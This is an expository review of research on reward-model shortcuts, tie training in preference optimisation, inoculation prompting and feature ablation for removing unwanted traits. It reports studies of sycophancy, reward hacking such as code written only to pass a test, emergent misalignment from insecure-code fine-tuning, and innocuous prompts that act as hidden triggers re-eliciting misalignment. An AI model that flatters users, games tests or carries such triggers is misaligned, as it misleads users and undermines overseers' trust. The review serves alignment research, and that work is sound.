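These shortcuts are also related to each other. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people describing a personal conflict. Other readers had judged these people to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A reward for shorter answers could therefore also reward flattery.

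### When correcting one bias increases another

Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when developers correct a reward model for one shortcut, but training changes another shortcut instead and the answers get no better. It can happen only when the shortcuts are related to each other and partly informative about quality. It can go unnoticed because developers usually test the correction on a fixed set of answers, whereas the language model produces new ones as it trains.

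With a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, the ideal result of training is a model that gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp[R(x,y)/β],

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward is g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence, and that the two features are normally distributed among the starting model's answers, with variance 1 and covariance c. Training then changes average confidence by

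(g₂ + c g₁)/β.

Removing the length term from the reward leaves a change in confidence of g₂/β. If longer answers tend to contain more hedging, c is negative, and rewarding length was lowering confidence. With g₁ = 1, g₂ = 0.4, β = 1 and c = −0.5, removing the length term moves the change in confidence from −0.1 to +0.4. If c were +0.5, the same correction would reduce the change from +0.9 to +0.4. The two cases differ only in c, which describes the starting model's answers, so a test on other answers cannot reveal the difference.

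The possible outcomes depend on what happens to the true quality of the answers and to the shortcuts that developers did not target.

| True quality | Other shortcuts unchanged | Another shortcut changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | success | contaminated success |
| Stays the same | no effect | substitution |
| Falls | overcorrection | substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues use a Gaussian model to prove that the same correction to the same reward model can lead to success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, depending only on the starting model. Any score calculated on the fixed set of answers is the same in all four cases, even one that uses the answers' true quality. The theorem does not establish how common these cases are.

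According to a second theorem, developers can tell these outcomes apart if they also examine answers from two language models, one trained with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. This follows almost directly from the outcomes being defined by differences between those answers. In practice, developers need some substitute for true quality, and a shortcut they didn't think to measure can still grow.

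### A length penalty in practice

To test the idea, Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. They repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
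| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice results would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and open-ended accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes in both. Flattery did not change significantly, even though it was linked with length in the other experiment.

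The experiment doesn't show that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may have left out reasoning that the model needed, in which case most of the loss came directly from the penalty. Both possibilities count as substitution, which requires only that another shortcut changes and that quality fails to improve.

They also re-tested a published correction that estimates how reward changes with length and removes the trend. Across five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter answers. In three of those four, this preference was stronger than the model's original preference for longer or shorter answers. The same-prompt comparison matters more for training, because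 a language model selects among possible answers to a given prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. They found that true quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works, though for two of these the evidence comes from their own re-tests. They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward, starting from at least two different language models, and measuring length, confidence and flattery along with correctness.

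### Training on ties

A possible remedy is to show the model that the shortcut doesn't matter. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in their shortcut features. They pick the winner of each tie at random, so the shortcut points to the winner only about half the time.

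Their theory concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the simplified version, a weighted sum of features determines the score of an answer. If Δ lists the feature differences between the preferred and the rejected answer, and θ is the change in the weights during training, the loss for one comparison is

−log σ(β θ·Δ),

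where σ turns a number into a probability. As long as the values of βθ·Δ stay small, training approaches weights that satisfy

Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Here μ contains the average differences, and Σ contains the averages of their squares and products. For one core feature and one shortcut, each with an average squared difference of 1, the shortcut's weight is

θₛ = (2/β)(μₛ − ρμ꜀)/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the average product of the two differences. A shortcut can therefore gain weight in two ways. Preferred answers may be longer on average, so that μₛ is not zero, or differences in length may go together with differences in quality, so that ρ is not zero. The two effects cancel only if μₛ happens to equal ρμ꜀. More comparisons of the same kind would not change these averages.

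Adding ties increases the shortcut's entry in Σ relative to the other entries, which stay in proportion to one another. With μ꜀ = 0.4, μₛ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the shortcut's weight without ties is 0.229 and the core feature's is 0.354, in units of 2/β. If half of the training pairs are ties in which the shortcut differs by as much as in ordinary comparisons, the shortcut's weight falls to 0.112 and the core feature's rises to 0.378.

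Moya and colleagues prove a general bound for shortcuts that vary equally in every direction. If α is the share of ordinary comparisons, λ₀ the average squared difference of each shortcut in them and σ² the same quantity in the ties, the overall size of the shortcut weights shrinks at least to the fraction

αλ₀ / [αλ₀ + (1 − α)σ²]

of its original value. With half the pairs being ties and equal variation, this is one half. The guarantee requires the weighted-sum model, small values of βθ·Δ, ties with identical core features and a further technical condition. It promises a reduction, and the shortcut's weight reaches zero only in the limit as ties make up nearly all the data.

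It also works only on shortcuts that differ within the ties. In the numerical example, the weight of the untouched feature rose. If that feature were a confident tone instead of a core feature, ties that varied only in length would have increased the model's reliance on that tone. Moya and colleagues suggest varying several suspected shortcuts at once, or making tie-like pairs from answers to different prompts when the shortcuts are unknown. Building good ties automatically remains an open problem.

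In the main experiment, a language model chose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size and the number of employees were shortcuts. In one test the shortcuts no longer predicted the better hotel, and in another they usually pointed to the worse one.

| Training | Shortcuts as in training | Shortcuts uninformative | Shortcuts reversed |
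|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The ties clearly helped, without hurting performance on data like the training data. Oddly, though, the model did better with reversed shortcuts than with uninformative ones. A model that still relied on the shortcuts should do worse when they are reversed. Either the two test sets differed in difficulty or the model had begun to weight the shortcuts slightly in the opposite direction, so the 22-point gain is a poor measure of how much the model still relies on them.

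### Choosing the most useful ties

Training on many ties takes additional computation, and a tie teaches the model nothing if the model already gives both answers the same score. In a follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (October 2026) work out how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on the shortcuts. They measure this reliance as the average squared contribution of the shortcuts to the difference in score between two answers.

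For a small added weight on the tie, the predicted reduction is proportional to

tanh(m/2) × a,

where m is the difference between the model's scores for the two tied answers. The first factor measures how strongly the tie pushes on the model, and a measures how far that push points towards less reliance, after the other weights have adjusted. A tie with a negative product would increase reliance. Choosing the ties with the largest values is the best choice for a given number of ties, as long as their total weight is small enough for interactions between them not to matter.

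Calculating a requires knowing the shortcuts and the shape of the loss. A simpler method ranks ties by |m|, which developers get by running the model on both answers. If the shortcut differences in the ties are normally distributed with the same pattern of variation as in the ordinary comparisons, the expected reduction is proportional to m tanh(m/2). This increases with |m|, so ranking by |m| is then the best method that uses only the scores.

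In simulations that matched the theory, the formula correctly predicted whether a single tie would raise or lower reliance in 99.8% of cases. On another version of the hotel task with the shortcuts reversed, a small language model reached 92.1% accuracy with 500 ties chosen by |m| and 74.6% with 500 chosen at random.

In a second task, the safer of two answers always won and usually contained more emojis. When the emoji pattern was reversed, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones. The researchers made these ties by removing the emojis from the safer answer, which they could do because they knew the shortcut and how to change it without affecting safety.

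Selection could do harm when the tied answers are not exactly equal. If one is actually better, a good model will score the two very differently, and ranking by |m| will favour that pair. Choosing the winner at random would then teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

### Recovering the core factors

Another approach separates the core features from the shortcuts before training the reward model. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that hidden factors generate each text and that the text contains enough information to recover them. Developers also have a record S of the shortcut, such as the length of each answer. The core factors are all the hidden factors statistically independent of S.

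Their first theorem requires the shortcut factors to vary enough with S. Specifically, any set of hidden values that cannot be defined through the core factors alone must have different probabilities for at least two values of S. A model of the assumed form that reproduces the joint distribution of texts and S then recovers the core factors up to an invertible transformation, so the recovered factors contain the same information as the true ones. S can be sufficient even if it has only two values.

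The second theorem requires several raters but no record of the shortcut. Each rater's score must be a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, plus noise, and the factors and weights must vary enough. The factors that all raters use are then identifiable. For example, if one rater uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses factors 3 to 5, the shared factors are 3 and 4. The shared factors are the core factors only if every rater uses all the core factors and no shortcut influences every rater. If all the raters liked longer answers, length would be mistaken for a core factor.

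The experiments test only the version with a recorded shortcut. In the first stage, a network compresses each text into two sets of numbers and learns to rebuild the text from them, while a penalty keeps one set independent of S. The second stage trains the reward model on that set alone. On artificial data, the recovered and true core factors predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

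To test for flattery, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to some of the answers in a question-and-answer dataset. In training, the phrase usually appeared in correct answers to users who had suggested the right answer. Across test sets where that pattern was weaker or reversed, the method's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores.

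In a second test, the reward model had to judge whether shoe reviews were positive. The positive reviews in the training data mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size. The lowest accuracy was 60% with the method and 31% without it.

The method greatly reduced the harm from both shortcuts, but 60% is still low for a choice between two labels. One reason may be that the topic was closely tied to the label in the training reviews, and there is a limit on removing a perfect shortcut. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that reproduces the distribution of texts exactly, and a small network falls far short of that with real language.

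### When length is a real sign of quality

Good answers are sometimes long because they contain more useful information, so preventing a reward model from using length may make it worse. The effect depends on how well the model scores content. If it detects every useful detail, length provides no further evidence of quality, and the model can ignore length while still giving many long answers higher scores. If it misses some details, length is additional evidence, and ignoring it lowers accuracy on existing answers, as ignoring colour does in the two-colour digits.

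This additional evidence can disappear once a language model trains on the reward, because the model can make its answers longer without making them more useful. Good accuracy on old comparisons, where length was linked to content, is therefore a weak argument for keeping length in the reward. But penalizing length can also do harm, as the drop in open-ended accuracy from 56% to 41% shows.

Ties deal with this better than a uniform penalty. A concise answer and a padded version of it have the same content, so a tie between them teaches the model not to reward padding. An answer that is longer because it adds useful facts is not tied with the concise one, so the model can still learn to prefer it. But someone has to tell padding from useful facts. According to a discussion under the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, ties based on careful judgements can reduce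 reliance on features that impress a hasty rater, but they cannot correct errors in the careful judgements.

Ng and colleagues' method is more vulnerable to the objection because it defines core factors as those independent of the shortcut. If thorough answers tend to be longer, thoroughness is not independent of length. When length is the recorded shortcut, the method would therefore treat thoroughness as part of the shortcut and discard it, even though raters value it for its own sake.

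Lamparth and colleagues distinguish between a correction that is too strong and one that removes useful information. To investigate which applies, developers can remove only part of the length term, train a language model on the corrected reward, and repeat this at several strengths. If the true quality of the answers rises and then falls as the correction gets stronger, a weaker correction is enough. If quality falls from the start, length was probably supplying information about quality that the rest of the reward model lacked.

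## Can a language model learn only the wanted part of data that always shows an unwanted trait?

Developers often fine-tune a language model, meaning they train it further on examples of good answers. Sometimes every example shows both a wanted trait and an unwanted one. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, built a simple case from short maths problems in English, each answered in Spanish and in capital letters. If developers want only the capitals, filtering out the Spanish answers would leave no data, and reweighting has no examples to favour because no answer shows capitals without Spanish. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 showed both traits, even on unrelated questions.

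In one respect this is harder than the case of cows that always stand on grass, because the wanted rule does not fit the training data. A model that answers in all-caps English matches none of the training answers.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan and colleagues proposed a remedy in October 2025, as did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. It has three steps:

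1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
2. Add the instruction to every training example, leave the answers as they are, and fine-tune in the usual way.
3. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

When the training instruction asked for Spanish, GPT-4.1 afterwards almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish with almost no capitalisation.

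The table shows three rules that a model could learn from the capitalised Spanish answers.

| Rule | Fits the original data | Fits the data with the instruction | Answers in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use Spanish and capitals | yes | yes | Spanish capitals |
| Use Spanish when asked, and always capitals | no | yes | English capitals |
| Use Spanish and capitals only after the instruction | no | yes | ordinary English |

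The instruction makes the wanted rule, in the middle row, consistent with the data, but the other two rules also fit because the wanted and unwanted traits are perfectly correlated. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on what it has learned before, including how to follow instructions.

### A shortcut in restaurant reviews

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on a shortcut of the kind that classifiers learn. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Tags on each review listed its topics, such as food or ambiance. They selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. In the test data they reversed the correlation, so a model that relied on ambiance would lose accuracy.

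The inoculation instructions were sentences such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best of six such instructions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Even the worst did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a corrective instruction at test time. Sentiment instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse than those that named ambiance.

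Although the tags made this shortcut unusually easy to notice, inoculation also beat the alternatives in a version where food was the shortcut and the reviews had no tags. A more important limitation is that ambiance did not determine the exact score. The model still had to read the review to tell a 3 from a 4, so training rewarded some attention to the core feature, whereas in the cow and camel example the background alone is enough to predict the label.

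### Why might asking for a trait prevent the model from learning it?

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.1% without the instruction and 90% with it. Under the usual loss, the push towards that word is proportional to one minus its probability, so it falls from 0.999 to 0.1. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so training still has to teach them. The bonus in unsupervised logit adjustment similarly accounts for the shortcut during training and is then removed.

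Wichers and colleagues turn this idea into a rough formula. For any trait,

change in use = k × (level in the training answers − level the untrained model shows with the instruction).

Here k measures how well learning carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Suppose k is 1, all training answers are in Spanish, and the untrained model answers in Spanish 95% of the time when instructed to. Fine-tuning then raises the use of Spanish without the instruction by only 5 percentage points. If the training answers are instead all in capitals, and the instruction never makes the untrained model use capitals, their use without the instruction rises by 100 points.

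The formula assumes that training fully reaches the level in the data and that k is about the same for all traits. In 32 measurements on a version of GPT-4.1, k was close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes. Inoculating against brevity worked well when Wichers and colleagues wanted playful answers but not brief ones, but when they wanted empathy without playfulness, the model learned neither. The formula explains this failure, because playful answers tend to be empathetic and the instruction to be playful therefore supplied both traits. Correcting a reward model for length can similarly affect other features linked to length.

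If the explanation is right, instructions that produce more of the trait in the untrained model should protect better. The correlation between the two was 0.90 for the ambiance reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests, which concerned flattery, harassment and code written only to pass a given test case. However, another model never wrote such code when instructed to, and several instructions still protected it. How much of the trait an instruction produces beforehand therefore helps predict how well it will protect, but an instruction can protect without producing the trait.

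Tan and colleagues also tested whether the meaning of the instruction matters. They first taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish, and then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers. The instruction "You are Bob." suppressed Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. "You are Alice." had a weaker effect on capitals. So the instruction can work through an association the model has only just learned, though not reliably.

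In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) confirmed that inoculation lowers the loss on answers that show the trait. They fine-tuned a model on malicious advice and scored its malice from 0 to 100. Training with random sentences left 97% of the malice that ordinary training produced, and training with neutral instructions left 95%. This is good evidence that not just any fixed sentence would work, at least with their training procedure.

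### Losing the wanted trait too

A model can also learn the last rule in the table, showing both traits only after the training instruction. Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated the experiment with capitalised Spanish in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and found that a fixed instruction suppressed both traits. Tan and colleagues had seen some loss of capitals in GPT-4.1 when they inoculated against Spanish, but none in a smaller model.

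In several of Riché and Warncke's other experiments, irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, also reduced the trained traits, but they did not in the experiment with capitalised Spanish. Most of the results come from a single training run per condition. Riché and Warncke conclude that inoculation has an effect of its own, but that part of the measured benefit can come from changing the prompt between training and testing.

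Using thousands of rephrasings of the instruction makes it harder for the model to tie everything it learns to one sentence. In the Spanish experiment, this restored much of the wanted trait but also some of the unwanted one.

To measure the same trade-off, Grant and colleagues wrote all the malicious advice in capitals, a harmless trait that the model should learn. Ordinary training produced 99.4% capitals and a malice score of 91.9. With three alternating instructions, these fell to 54.8% and 31.5. A single instruction almost eliminated the malice but also prevented the model from learning to use capitals.

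### When the unwanted trait returns

Much of this research concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful answer, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions too. Inoculation can greatly reduce this: in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), strong instructions lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic used the method in some of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

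However, a prompt can often still bring out the trait. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on five kinds of bad advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The smaller model then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without any instruction and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction.

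Harmless triggers are more worrying than instructions to be malicious, which unsurprisingly make a model misbehave. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in models inoculated during training on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that sentences similar in form to the training instruction can act as triggers even when they mean the opposite. Training the model on its own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

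Kwon and colleagues looked for what the triggers have in common. For each test prompt, they compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state on the inoculated training examples. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of similarity and how strongly a prompt brought the trait back.

| Trait and model size | Similar internal state | Similar text |
|---|---|---|
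| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Developers could therefore use internal similarity to choose which prompts to test, but the correlations do not show that a similar internal state causes the trait to return.

Hidden triggers also occur without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The harmless data made the misalignment harder to notice but did not remove it. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on ordinary questions but was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a Python code template.

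### A few clean examples

Clean examples help more when developers combine them with inoculation. In the Spanish case, a clean example would be an English answer in capitals to a prompt without the instruction. It contradicts both unwanted rules in the first table, because it shows that the model should then use capitals but not Spanish.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) call this stratified inoculation. They assume that 5% of the training set is clean and repeat those examples until they fill 25% of the training positions. They pair the clean examples with varied ordinary prompts and the rest with the inoculation instruction.

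Across six pairs of traits, this method suppressed the unwanted trait more than standard inoculation did and, on average, kept more of the wanted one. Repeating the clean examples just as often but with the instruction on all of them helped less, so the gain comes partly from showing the wanted behaviour without the instruction. The repeated 5% suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as 25% or 50% distinct clean examples did without repetition.

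Mistaking a mixed example for a clean one does more harm than the reverse. It teaches the model the unwanted trait without the instruction, and enough of these mistakes substantially weakened suppression of the trait. Putting the instruction on clean examples weakened suppression little. Developers should therefore treat an example as clean only if they are confident it is, even if that leaves few clean examples.

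A model trained with stratified inoculation can still show the trait when users request it. On a task with reckless advice about extreme sports, Africa and Holmes found that 32% of one model's answers to general questions were misaligned when users typed the training instruction or a close variant.

### Adapters and new tokens in place of prompts

An instruction works poorly if the model refuses it or cannot carry it out. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore supply the unwanted trait through an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. They first train this adapter on separate data that show only the unwanted trait, then freeze it and train a second adapter on the mixed data. Finally, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

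One experiment fine-tuned a model on French answers written in a cipher it did not know, with French as the wanted trait and the cipher as the unwanted one. An instruction to use the cipher could not prevent the model from learning it, because the model could not follow the instruction. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, although the fine-tuning data contained no unencoded French words. The adapters also did well in two other cases where prompts failed to produce the unwanted trait, one with hate speech and one with a model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

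Across nine experiments and five model families, the basic adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Versions that learned when to reduce the adapter's influence kept more of the wanted trait, but they suppressed the unwanted trait less and left more hidden triggers. The results were too uncertain to show how much better the adapters are on average. In Africa and Holmes's comparison on the sports task, an inoculation adapter made the unwanted trait harder to trigger in two of three models but also erased the wanted trait of including historical background.

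Africa and Holmes replace the instruction with a token that the model has never seen. They train the token on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait, use it for stratified inoculation, and delete it before release so that users cannot type it. On the sports task, this lowered the rate from 32% to 0.1%. The trait is still in the model, though. In two of the three models, attackers with access to the weights could partly recover it by searching for strange strings of text.

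The token did not help much against flattery. On maths problems where users proposed wrong answers, one model agreed 29.8% of the time after ordinary training and 27.4% with the token. Stratified inoculation with an English instruction lowered this to 17.7%. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) points out that the model has to correct the user's mistake as well as stop agreeing with it. On its maths test, inoculation rarely produced a genuine correction.

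### Removing the concept inside the model

Developers can also look inside a model and disable features that should not affect its answers. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) propose SHIFT, a method for doing this in classifiers built on a language model. It requires a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The aim is for each feature to have a meaning people can recognise.

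SHIFT estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy and selects the most important ones for inspection. A person looks at texts that activate each selected feature and at the words the feature makes more or less likely, then judges whether it is relevant to the task. SHIFT sets the irrelevant features to zero. Developers can then train the classifier a little more on the same data.

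Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a classifier trained to identify profession from biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender also predicted every training label. They inspected 67 features and judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language. They used no additional labelled biographies. The table gives results on a balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

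| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 features using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is consistent with the limit on removing a perfect shortcut, because SHIFT does not remove all information about gender. A feature that responded to medical vocabulary would predict gender perfectly in the training set, but a person would keep it because it represents medicine rather than gender. The training data alone cannot support that distinction, so SHIFT relies on the person's judgement to make it.

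The demonstration used a language model with only 70 million parameters, and inspecting features by hand would take longer if a classifier depended on more of them. The method also depends on the quality of the features. When Marks and colleagues tried individual neurons instead, they could interpret almost none of them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model and uses the resulting accuracy to measure how well different autoencoders separate concepts. It tests them on Amazon reviews as well as biographies. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the biographies. Much of the evidence for SHIFT therefore comes from one kind of task.

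Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Developers identify directions in the model's internal activity that represent the unwanted concept, then remove the activity along those directions during training so that the model has to rely on other features. This is almost the opposite of inoculation, which strengthens the unwanted trait during training.

Riché and colleagues tested the method in their nine experiments. On average, it balanced the two traits less well than inoculation prompting or adapters did, but it did slightly better than prompting in the three cases where an instruction could not produce the trait. Its average may be weaker because the training answers still show the unwanted trait, so the model may learn another way to produce it after the original directions are removed.

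### What developers have to know

Each method needs information that the mixed training data do not contain.

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | an accurate description of the unwanted trait, and usually a model that can show it when asked |
| Stratified inoculation | the same, plus a few examples known to be clean |
| Inoculation adapters | separate data that show only the unwanted trait |
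| New token | pairs of answers with and without the trait, plus clean examples |
| SHIFT | a sparse autoencoder, and a person who can recognise irrelevant features |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | internal directions that represent the unwanted concept |

Inoculation may not work if the instruction describes the unwanted trait too vaguely. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested instructions against a preference for a particular animal, which models can pick up from training data that never openly express it. Instructions that did not name the preference specifically enough failed to suppress it. Developers who suspect their data contain a harmful tendency but do not know which one could not write a sufficiently specific instruction. SHIFT is more useful here because nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, though somebody must still recognise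 it among the features.

Neither approach is guaranteed to work in general. The formula for inoculation treats k as constant, but an instruction can also suppress the wanted trait. The formula also does not predict which later prompts will bring the unwanted trait back. For SHIFT, no theorem guarantees that the autoencoder will separate gender from profession. If one feature represented both, removing it would discard part of what the classifier needs, while keeping it would preserve the shortcut.
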